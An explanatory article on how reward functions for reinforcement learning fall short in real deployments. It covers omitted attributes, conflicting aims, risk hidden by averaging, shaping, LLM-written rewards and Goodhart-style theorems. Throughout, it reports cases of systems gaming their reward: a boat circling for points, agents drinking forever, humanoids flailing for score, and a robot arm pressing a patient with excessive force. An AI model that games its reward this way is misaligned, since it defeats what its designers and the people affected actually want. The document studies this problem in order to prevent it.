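# Reward specification for real-world reinforcement learning: incomplete, conflicting and risk-sensitive rewards

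## What is a reward function, and how does it fall short outside the laboratory?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error, without being shown the right ones. After each action, the program's situation changes and it receives a number, called a reward. Over many rounds, it shifts towards actions that led to larger rewards. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. Researchers have used the method to reach superhuman play in board and video games, and engineers have applied it to robot arms, data-centre cooling, recommender systems and language models. In a game the reward can be the score, but outside games somebody usually has to decide what the reward should measure.

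### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts, $\langle S, A, p, r, \gamma \rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of states. A state describes the situation at one moment: for a warehouse robot, say, its position, its battery charge and what it is carrying.
- $A$ is the set of actions open to the system.
- $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the transition function, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
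- $r(s, a, s')$ is the reward function, which gives one number for each such step.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the current state and action are known, earlier history does not help predict the next state.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the system (the "agent", in the field's vocabulary) chooses an action in each situation. Following a policy from some starting state produces a chain of states, actions and rewards, called a trajectory. The return is the sum of the rewards along that chain, with later ones discounted: $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ Because the transitions are partly random, the same policy yields a different return on different runs. Training therefore aims at the policy with the highest expected discounted return, written $J(\pi)$:

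$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the number the reward function gives for step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all runs that policy $\pi$ could produce, weighted by their probability.

Setting the discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 keeps the sum of an endless stream of rewards finite (a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99). It also determines how far ahead the system plans, so choosing $\gamma$ is a decision about what matters, even if the designer doesn't think of it that way. Suppose a medical policy makes one decision an hour with $\gamma = 0.99$. A side effect that appears thirty days later is 720 steps ahead, and $0.99^{720}$ is about 0.0007, so its penalty adds almost nothing to the sum.

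This formula captures little of a designer's purpose beyond what $r$ encodes, and anything $r$ omits has no effect on which policy ranks highest. Since $r$ gives only one number per step, someone has to combine several aims into that number before training starts. And because $\mathbb{E}$ takes an average, two policies with the same average return rank equally, even if one occasionally ends in disaster.

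### The true objective, the metric and the reward

Introductory treatments tend to take the reward function as given. In practice, the person who has the goal is separate from the program that receives the reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats this as a distinct case, in which a designer has a purpose in mind and gives a learning agent a signal that should reflect it.

The true objective is what the people responsible for a system want from it, whether or not anyone has written it down. The metric is the measurement they use to judge the finished system. The proxy reward is the number they train the system on, as a stand-in for the true objective. All three can coincide, but they can also differ for ordinary reasons.

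One reason is speed of learning. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) formally separates the task metric $M$, which scores a whole trajectory, from the reward $r$, which scores single steps. Its test bed is a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. $M$ is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry.

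A designer could use that as the reward, giving 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. But this reward is sparse. An agent that starts out moving at random has nothing to learn from until it has found the water, drunk, crossed the grid and eaten. So designers often reward the intermediate step as well. The best reward that Singh, Lewis and Barto found for a version of this world in 2009 gives −0.05 for a step on which the agent is hungry and thirsty, but only −0.01 if it is hungry and not thirsty. The difference encourages the agent to drink only because drinking is a step towards eating. If the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is at least as high as the reward for being fed, then, as Booth and colleagues note, the best policy is to walk to the water and keep drinking, and the agent never eats.

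That is a miniature case of reward hacking: raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true objective.

Another reason is that many objectives cannot be measured directly. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) divides reward design into steps. The designer asks why each stated aim matters until only fundamental objectives remain, finds measurable variables for each, and then chooses which variables to include in the reward and how to weight them. In the paper's driving example, "drive safely" leads to "minimise collisions", which is measured by peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). This is a sensible proxy because a crash produces a violent jolt, but a slow scrape along a row of parked cars would hardly register, and the emergency braking that prevents a crash would register strongly. Shi and Knox expect some proxies to be gameable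 and suggest using several at once, so that a system can satisfy all of them only by doing something close to what the designer wanted.

The metric and the reward can diverge even when both count the same events. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) points out that many research papers train an agent on discounted return but report its average return per episode. Suppose one policy earns 1 point immediately and another earns 2 points after 100 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the second is worth about 0.73 at the start, so training favours the first even though the second earns more points.

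### Nine obstacles to real-world use

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, then at Google Brain and DeepMind, wanted to explain why a method with such striking results in simulation had spread so slowly to real systems. They listed nine obstacles. Six concern data and machinery:

- learning from fixed logs of an older controller
- learning on the live system from few samples
- large, continuous sets of states and actions
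- states that the system can observe only in part (nobody measures the wear inside a motor, or what a user is thinking)
- delays in sensors, actuators or rewards
- the need to choose actions in real time

Two more are safety constraints that the system should never, or only rarely, violate, and operators who want explanations. The remaining one, sixth on the list, is reward functions that are "unspecified, multi-objective, or risk-sensitive".

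*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) is a later, longer version. It reorders the list and rewords the sixth item as "multi-objective or poorly specified". The new heading omits risk, but the discussion still covers it, including how a policy performs for each group of users or machines as well as on average.

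The list is based on expert judgement rather than a count of failed projects. The 2020 experiments, including one that mixes a task reward with a safety reward, use simulated balancing and walking tasks, so they can show that an obstacle degrades learning but not how often it makes a deployment fail. People who work on applications nevertheless continue to refer to the list. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey whose subjects include the control of particle accelerators, repeats the nine items and calls the reward the most critical and most difficult design choice in any application.

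### Silent, conflicting and averaged rewards

The sixth item bundles together three problems that have different causes and, as far as anyone knows, different remedies.

Omission is perhaps the least visible failure, where an under-specified reward leaves out part of the true objective. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report that system and product owners often have no clear picture of what they want to optimise. Engineers train an agent on one metric, and people then discover others that they need to maintain or improve. An older controller, or the staff who ran the system by hand, may have kept dozens of quantities within sensible limits without being asked, so nobody wrote them into a specification. Operators also often assume safety constraints without stating them, and violations are likely to be too rare in the logs for anyone to infer the constraints from the data.

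Another difficulty for recommender systems is that some of what matters is not recorded. If a user does not respond to a suggestion, the logs may not show whether the suggestion was poor or the user never saw it. Even a designer who knows that this difference matters then has no way to include it in the reward.

Objectives can conflict even when the designers have left nothing out of the reward. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' 2020 paper gives examples from three fields. The operators of a robot arm want it to perform its task well and quickly while using little energy and limiting wear on its joints. A policy that learns from health records to assist doctors has to balance aggressive treatment of a disease against the patient's reaction to the treatment, within limits of time and drug supply. A recommender system has to increase engagement while bringing in revenue, holding down costs, keeping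 its suggestions diverse and treating users fairly. A better algorithm would not remove the conflict in any of these cases because, at some point, moving the arm faster takes more energy, for example.

The usual response is to give each aim its own reward and add them up with weights, $r = \sum_j \alpha_j r_j$. The weights $\alpha_j$ alone determine how much of one aim is worth how much of another, and this trade-off can't be seen in the total. A rise in the total might mean that everything improved, or that engagement went up a lot and diversity collapsed. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators track the total for each component separately, so that people with a stake in the system can see how it trades one aim against another.

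Weighted sums remain common. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), developers of language models typically use fixed weights to balance helpfulness, harmlessness, conciseness and factual accuracy. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) lists reward weighting and delayed rewards among the difficulties engineers met in a real deployment at a research factory, though a single research site is weak evidence of how common these difficulties are in industry. In robotics, *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) notes that combining conflicting aims into one reward can create strong local optima, where learning settles on an undesired behaviour because every small change away from it lowers the return.

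The last problem is that expected return is an average, so it can hide bad outcomes for a minority. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that an algorithm in a factory has to work on every robot, and a recommender system has to work for every user. Expected return measures neither. Suppose a change to a recommender system makes 95 users out of 100 better off by 1 point each and the other 5 worse off by 10 points each. The total rises by 45 points, so a system that maximises expected return adopts the change. Whether the owners would adopt it depends on who the five are and what happened to them. A reward can therefore include everything that matters, with weights that everyone accepts, and still lead to a policy that its owners would reject. They also need a way to count bad outcomes more heavily, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst given fraction of outcomes.

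### Why a game score hides all of this

Chess shows why laboratory research could make so much progress without running into any of these problems. The rules define winning, so a reward of 1 for a win leaves nothing out, and winning is the only aim. Maximising the average reward is reasonable because training games take place in a simulator, where a terrible loss is no worse than a narrow one and the next game starts from a fresh board.

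A live recommender system differs in each of these respects. Its owners have not fully worked out what they want, the goals they can name conflict, and a user who has had a bad experience cannot be reset. The system learns while in use, so bad runs affect real people. The same problems arise in a hospital, and for a robot that must keep working with the same joints.

A game score is not always a safe reward, though. It is safe in chess because people want exactly what the rules count, but many games lack that property. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* describes a well-known case from a boat-racing game, in which the boat spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the race track. The people who set up the training wanted the boat to race well and used points as a proxy, because they had assumed that a boat with many points would be racing well.

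### A delivery robot with three routes

An invented example shows exactly how aims can conflict. A delivery robot can take one of three routes across a town. Each day its owner scores its punctuality and its care of the cargo, and writes the scores as a pair with punctuality first. Higher scores are better.

The scores measure punctuality and cargo condition, in that order. Route A scores (10, 0) because its parcels arrive on time but in poor condition. Route B scores (4, 4). Route C scores (0, 10) because every parcel arrives intact but late. The owner cares about both measures but has not yet decided how to weigh one against the other.

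## Why do designers leave things out of the reward?

The owner of the delivery robot knew which two things mattered and could score both. Most designers first have to work out what matters, and some of it is hard to measure. Even a reward that covers everything may be too sparse for a program to learn from. So designers add hints, leave out what they can't measure, and adjust the numbers until the behaviour looks right.

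Designers get little guidance on how to write a reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that the standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto, spends four paragraphs on designing a reward when no performance metric exists. Many researchers never have to design one because they report results on established benchmarks that come with a reward (Roy, 2024, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

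Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. They studied ten of these closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details. Their results describe how researchers wrote rewards in those years, which may differ from the rewards used in any carmaker's vehicles on the road.

### Hints for a success that is too rare

Much of the value of a drive depends on whether the car arrives, but a reward for arriving is sparse because an untrained agent almost never gets there. Designers therefore add rewards for behaviour that tends to lead to success, a practice known as reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers, and arguably in two more. The extra rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, keep their distance, overtake or steer straight. One paper's reward function penalised every lane change.

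Each of these is a guess about how to drive well, and each can be wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a swerving driver. A paper on a racing game reports that its car did not take the best line, partly because the reward favoured the middle of the track.

Real aims can conflict too. A penalty for fuel use discourages acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. But if the penalty has the right weight, the car will almost never crash to save fuel, and a trade-off between two real aims can leave people better off. A car that earns extra reward for staying in the middle of the lane, by contrast, has not achieved anything people wanted.

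Eight of the closely studied papers used shaping, but only two acknowledged it, and none described which rewards were hints and which were the true reward. When a trained car in one of these papers crashes often, a reader can't easily tell whether the car learned badly or the reward favored that behavior.

### Hints that cannot change the best policy

Shaping can be safe. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one family of hints never changes which policy is best. The designer picks a function $\Phi$, called the potential, that gives each state a number for how promising it looks. The hint for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then the discounted change in that number:

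$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The system trains on $r + F$ instead of $r$. Over a run of $T$ steps, the hints add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, at the same discount. The term $\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)$ vanishes if the designer sets $\Phi$ to zero wherever a run ends. In an endless run it shrinks towards zero, as long as $\Phi$ is bounded. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. The hints shift the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so they can't change the ranking.

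Suppose a robot starts ten steps from a goal that gives 10 points and ends the run, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$. A designer adds 1 point for every step towards the goal. Walking straight there earns about 19 discounted points. Stepping forward and back forever earns the extra point on every second step, for a discounted total of about 50, so a robot following the best policy never reaches the goal.

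Now the designer switches to a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal. The first step forward earns 1.09 points and the step back loses 0.90. The discounted hints add up to 10 points for either robot, so the robot that reaches the goal ends up about 9 points ahead, just as it would without hints.

Some hints don't fit this form, such as a flat penalty for changing lanes. The form requires that moving left and back again earn the same as staying put, but the penalty would apply to both moves. A potential also preserves only the goals already in the true reward, so if $r$ omits the passengers' comfort, safe hints won't add it.

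### Attributes that nobody listed

If a reward omits an attribute, outcomes that differ only in that attribute receive the same reward. For example, if a driving reward counts progress but not comfort, hard acceleration is not penalized, and training will produce a policy that accelerates hard whenever doing so shortens the journey.

Knox and colleagues name eight attributes that matter in driving: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside. Passengers, manufacturers, cyclists, residents and others have a stake in these, and their priorities may differ by region. Official metrics cover far less. For example, California requires companies to report miles per disengagement, which captures only distance and one kind of bad event, the automatic mode switching off or a safety driver taking over.

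Knox and colleagues then tried to turn three of the attributes into formulas and had trouble with each. The obvious measure of progress is the share of the route that the car completes. A car that always stops halfway and a car that completes half of its trips and declines the rest both average 0.5, but the researchers would much rather use the second as a taxi. Breaking the law can bring fines, lost time or prison, which have no common unit. Passenger experience includes the moment of fear when a driver brakes later than the passenger would have, even if nothing happens.

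One proposal is to express every term in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. The US Department of Transportation, for example, already valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. People can at least debate prices like this, but the reward will still omit any attribute that nobody thought of.

### A crash halfway or a car that stays parked

A reward can also include an attribute but give it almost no weight. To find such cases, Knox and colleagues took two runs that people would rank without hesitation and calculated which earned the higher return. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could do the calculation for nine of the ten papers they studied closely, and in seven of those the car that crashed earned the higher return.

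For example, the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator that several of the papers used, gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts only 0.00002 points for complete collision damage. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway earns about 501 points, while a parked car earns 0. Damage is technically part of this reward, but its weight is so small that it is effectively left out.

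For the two rewards that ranked the parked car above the crash, there is a further question: how risky could driving become before staying parked earned more? The answer is the indifference point, the probability of success $p$ at which the two options tie:

$$G(\text{idle}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose the return $G$ of a run is −10 for a crash, −5 for staying parked and 10 for a successful trip. If a trip succeeds with probability $p$, driving and parking have the same expected return when $-5 = 10p - 10(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.25$. Driving is therefore better than parking as long as more than one trip in four succeeds. At $p = 0.25$, there is one successful trip for every three crashes. If a trip is 1 km long and crashes happen halfway through, the car drives $1/3 + 1/2 \approx 0.83$ km per collision.

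One of the two real cases is a 2018 paper on crossing intersections. Knox and colleagues estimate a return of −10.1 for a crash, −1 for waiting until time runs out and 0.8 for a successful crossing. Crossing and waiting therefore have the same expected return when the probability of success is $p = 9.1/10.9$, or about 0.835, which is roughly five successful crossings per crash. A crossing is about 20 metres, so the break-even point is one collision every 0.11 km. By the same arithmetic, moving that point to one collision every 100,000 km would take a crash penalty of about 9 million points, compared with the 10 used in the paper.

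None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the estimated record of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest one, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that driver would earn more reward by driving than by staying parked.

The comparison is rough. The figure for drunk teenagers comes from multiplying an ordinary crash rate by 37, many of the returns rest on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine papers is about the racing game, where crashes injure no one. But the gap is 2,000-fold, so even large errors in these assumptions would not change the conclusion.

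Designers may keep the penalties low deliberately, because an untrained policy crashes constantly and a penalty of 9 million would quickly teach it to stay parked. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that the true reward describes the task and so shouldn't depend on how well the current policy drives. To avoid the problem, a designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small collision weight and raise it to its real value as the driving improves. They leave it to later work to show that this is practical.

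These comparisons are among eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose for any reward function. Failing some of the checks shows that the reward is faulty, while failing others is only a reason to look more closely.

| Check | What to look for | A failure means | In the driving papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for behaviour, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | Fault | 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 studied closely discussed a guarantee |
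| Preference order | Two runs that people rank one way and the return ranks the other way | Fault | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference point | A tolerance for risk that people would not accept | Fault | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained policies that raises the return | Fault | Nothing blatant; the racing car that kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that people care about and the reward omits | Warning | Example given: passenger experience |
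| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | Warning | Example given: a collision penalty plus repair costs |
| Trial-and-error design | Changes to the reward that serve only to make an algorithm succeed | Warning | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, discount factor, time step and end conditions | Warning | 9 of the 10 studied closely |

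### Weights tuned by trial and error

All eight teams wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy on it, looked at the result and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied. Booth and colleagues later surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

This habit may explain why some omissions remain. Designers correct the faults they see in the settings they test. If the reward omits an attribute that turns out well in those tests, nothing prompts them to add it. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers train for longer after settling on a reward than while tuning it, which gives the final training run more time to expose faults that the short tests missed.

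Booth and colleagues asked whether a reward tuned in this way suits only the algorithm the designer tuned it with. They used the Hungry Thirsty grid world, where the agent has to drink before it can eat. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again. The rank correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean unrelated ones.

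They also compared four algorithms on a smaller set of 107 rewards, and the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Under one reward, the algorithm DDQN averaged about 232,000 steps without hunger over its training, and A2C averaged 107 steps.

These results come from a single small environment. Some of the disagreement is also expected, because changing the discount factor can change which policy is best under a given reward. Even so, near-zero correlations are a problem for anyone who compares algorithms on a reward tuned for one of them.

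Booth and colleagues watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, design a reward for the same world in a one-hour session. Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy fell short of the task when the food and water were in opposite corners. Nearly all participants (97%) used shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward. Twenty-two tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easiest layouts, but 15 of them had passed over an earlier reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

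The researchers trace many of the faulty rewards to a misunderstanding. Most participants (83%) scored each state separately by how good it seemed, but the algorithm adds up the scores over time. One participant gave 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry and not thirsty, −0.35 for fed and thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. This looks reasonable as a ranking of states, but the best policy under these scores is to stand at the water and drink forever.

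A rough calculation shows why, taking the food to be nine steps from the water, the farthest it could be in this participant's grid. The agent earns at most 2.7 points walking to the food. It can then eat for about ten steps at 1 point each before it becomes thirsty, and it loses 9 points on the nine steps back. The trip earns 3.7 points over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step, while an agent that never leaves the water gets 0.3 per step. Only 30% of the participants mentioned rewards accumulating.

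Booth and colleagues suggest writing two rewards, one that defines the task and another that helps the algorithm learn. They also think their results support inverse reward design, which treats a hand-written reward as evidence of what the designer wants.

### Would it be easier to state a goal?

If experts struggle to think in sums, people without training might do better by naming the result they want. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested this in *Goals vs. Rewards*. In their study, a goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end, such as where a suitcase is, and a reward was a table of points for combinations of facts and actions. Fifteen people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car carrying a passenger, and tried to write a goal and a reward that would produce the same behaviour.

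Participants got 47% of the rewards right but only 18% of the goals. The usual mistake was to list a fact that was true only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase it later put down. In a follow-up with five people, the videos marked each fact that became false, and participants got 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards right. People still preferred goals. In the main study, 87% found them easier to specify, and writing a reward took nearly twice as long.

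Rani and colleagues expected people to leave things out of the reward, but participants more often put in too much. This is probably because the interface showed them every relevant fact, about six or seven per task, and they only had to choose. The samples are small and the tasks contain no chance events, so the study can't settle much about real systems. It does suggest that people can pick the right items from a complete list, which the designer of a self-driving car doesn't have.

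### Do language models write better rewards?

Researchers have since used language models to automate much of the trial and error. In Eureka (2024), the model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes a batch of reward functions as short programs. The software trains a policy on each one, keeps the reward with the best task score, and gives the model data on how each of its terms behaved during training, so that the model can write a revised batch.

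*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh, Anthropic and its fellows programme, introduces a benchmark called BIRD for comparing such systems. The team implemented 14 published methods and compared six of them on simulated robot-control tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. REvolve had the best overall score in three of the four task groups, but no method was best on every task, and the other five differed little from one another.

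The team also tested 30 individual design choices from these methods and from their own ideas. Only four clearly helped:

- letting the model see its last four turns
- summarising the feedback it receives
- ranking rewards by task success
- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward during training

Two new methods that stack a few simple choices on an existing one then outranked all six.

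Language models can find rewards that train well, and the BIRD team notes that these typically far surpass human-written ones. But they may leave out just as much. The team attributes the small gains from later rounds to the model mostly adjusting weights in a sum, as human designers do. They also measured the distance between the generated rewards and the reference reward, which people had written for each benchmark task and the model never saw. On ten robot-arm tasks, this distance fell significantly over five rounds in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10.

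High scores most visibly failed to match the designers' intentions on two tasks in which a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. Of 67 trained policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the humanoids flailed their way forward, and two human raters judged all 9 policies unnatural. The team then wrote simple scripts that hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned about as much reward. The people who wrote the reference reward had left out most of what distinguishes walking from other movement, so a search for high scores did not favor natural walking. In another task, a robot arm scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kg.

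The rating study is very small. Both raters were among the paper's authors and knew its purpose, but not which method had produced each clip. They both rated naturalness for only 17 clips, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.54. Of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoids, 70 were the lowest possible, whatever the score, so the nine cases can't show that optimizing the reward made the movement worse. Across all the benchmarks, the raters judged 75 clips successful and only 11 of those unnatural. The scripts are better evidence because anyone can run them and check the reward.

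Some methods use a vision-language model instead of a benchmark score to judge each policy from video frames. This might catch a robot that hops backwards. In BIRD, however, the model's ratings differed most from the benchmark score on the highest-scoring policies. Video also does not show how hard a robot arm is pressing.

Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, describe a related fault in language models, which tend to include reward terms that merely sound relevant. In a scissors task, a model rewarded how far open the scissors were, and the simulated hand learned to hold them slightly open and collect points without completing the task. The researchers work out in advance which terms cause success and have the language model drop the rest. They report that this matches the best existing methods without any revision for the new task.

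The trial and error now happens earlier, because building the causal map requires training policies on many differently weighted rewards. The map also depends on the success score used to build it. If being gentle with a patient does not raise that score, a gentleness term would presumably look irrelevant, and the language model would have reason to remove it.

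## What happens when a flawed reward is optimised harder?

A robot whose reward omits gentleness may still be gentle early in training. At that stage, it can raise its score in many harmless ways, such as learning to find the patient's arm. Pressing too hard may only start to raise the score once those improvements run out. Optimising the same reward can therefore improve the robot's behaviour early in training and worsen it later.

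This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with exams. Marks usually track how well students know a subject, but students with strong enough incentives may cheat, which raises their marks without improving their knowledge.

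### A budget with two uses

The effect doesn't depend on cheating. Suppose a town spends a share $x$ of a fixed budget on roads and the rest, $1-x$, on schools. Both have diminishing returns, and the true value of the split is

$$V(x) = \sqrt{x} + \sqrt{1-x}$$

The proxy reward is $x$, so it counts only the money for roads.

| Proxy, $x$ | True value, $V(x)$ |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 |
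| 0.8 | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 1.26 |
| 0.99 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

At $x = 0.2$, moving one hundredth of the budget to roads adds about 0.011 to the first term and takes about 0.006 from the second, so the proxy and the true value rise together. At $x = 0.5$ the gain and the loss are equal. After that, each move takes more from the schools term than it adds to the roads term, so the true value falls while the proxy rises as steadily as before.

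Anyone who checks the proxy only on splits between 0.2 and 0.5 will find that it ranks them all correctly. Much of the loss also comes late. Moving the last hundredth of the budget loses 0.095, more than moving from 0.5 to 0.8.

### Attributes that can fall without limit

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version. They describe the world by a list of attributes. People's utility rises with each attribute, but limited resources mean that the attributes cannot all increase forever. The proxy counts only some of them, and an agent keeps changing the world until the proxy reaches its maximum.

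If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

That need not be a disaster. In the town, the schools end up with nothing and the true value is still 1.0. The main theorem gives the conditions under which things get much worse. Pick any level of utility, however low. Optimising the proxy will eventually push utility down to that level or below, whichever attributes the proxy counts and whatever algorithm the agent uses, if two conditions hold:

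- Changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Formally, for every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact (closed and bounded).
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Diminishing returns are the usual way to meet the first condition. For example, the condition holds when costs and utilities add up across attributes, raising any attribute always costs at least some minimum amount, and the utility gained per unit of cost shrinks towards zero. The town has diminishing returns but fails the second condition, because spending on schools can't go below zero.

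Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worked example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and the proxy counts only the first two attributes. Optimising the proxy first raises utility to 20, when all four attributes reach 5. If no attribute can go below zero, utility then falls to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and the other two at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted every choice of two attributes for the proxy, and in each case utility ended below its starting value.

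The theorem assumes that the agent never stops, that nobody revises the proxy and that nothing protects the omitted attributes. Without these assumptions, optimising an incomplete proxy can help. If the agent kept every omitted attribute at its current value, each gain in the proxy would produce an equal gain in utility, but this is hard to do when there are many such attributes and nobody has listed them.

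People can also revise the proxy as they go. At $x = 0.2$, an extra pound for roads is worth twice as much as one for schools, so the proxy should count only roads until the two are worth the same, when the town should change it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly changing the proxy in this way guarantees improvement if people check often relative to how fast the agent changes the world, and if the agent lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one that the proxy counts. If the agent may also waste resources, turning it off immediately gives the best guarantee.

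A reward can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give a little reward for an instrumental goal, meaning a state that is useful only as a step towards the real one. In its main example, reaching the real goal earns a large proxy reward $M$ but commits the agent to a very long wait in an ordinary state. Staying at the instrumental goal earns a higher average reward, $M/20$, so a policy that maximises the average proxy reward stays there, much like the Hungry Thirsty agent that drinks forever and never eats.

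### Which proxies can be hacked?

Since so many proxies can fail, it would help to know which ones can't. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, the paper that also describes the spinning boat, call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

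Here $J_1$ is the expected return under the true reward and $J_2$ is that under the proxy. The proxy is unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable. It gives 1 point for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner prefers the two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because the kitchen can at most cancel the advantage of one counted room.

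That safety disappears if the robot may act at random. One robot might clean only the attic, on half of all days, while another cleans the attic on 40% of days and the kitchen every day. The first scores 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. The second scores 0.4 under the proxy but 1.4 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank the two policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues consider the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions with any probabilities. They prove that a proxy is unhackable on this set only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same return.

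The reason is geometric. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward for each pair times how often the policy visits it, with later visits discounted. Each policy can therefore be treated as a point whose coordinates are its discounted visit counts, and each reward function ranks these points by how far they lie in one direction. If the proxy and the true reward point in different directions, some step increases the proxy return while decreasing the true return. The points for stochastic policies fill a solid region, because small changes in the action probabilities can move a point in any direction within it. A small enough step from inside the region therefore always reaches another policy.

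Considering only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because these also fill solid regions. With a finite list of policies there are gaps between the points, and Skalse and colleagues claimed that a useful unhackable proxy then always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Stanford, corrects this claim, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on one line. With two policies, for example, any reward that distinguishes them either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it.

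The correction is minor. The paper also reproves the main theorem by a more general method, which covers a second kind of mistake, where the reward is right but the agent plans in an inaccurate simulation of the world. On any solid region of policies, two simulations that rank the policies differently will rank some pair in opposite orders, unless one of them gives every policy the same value.

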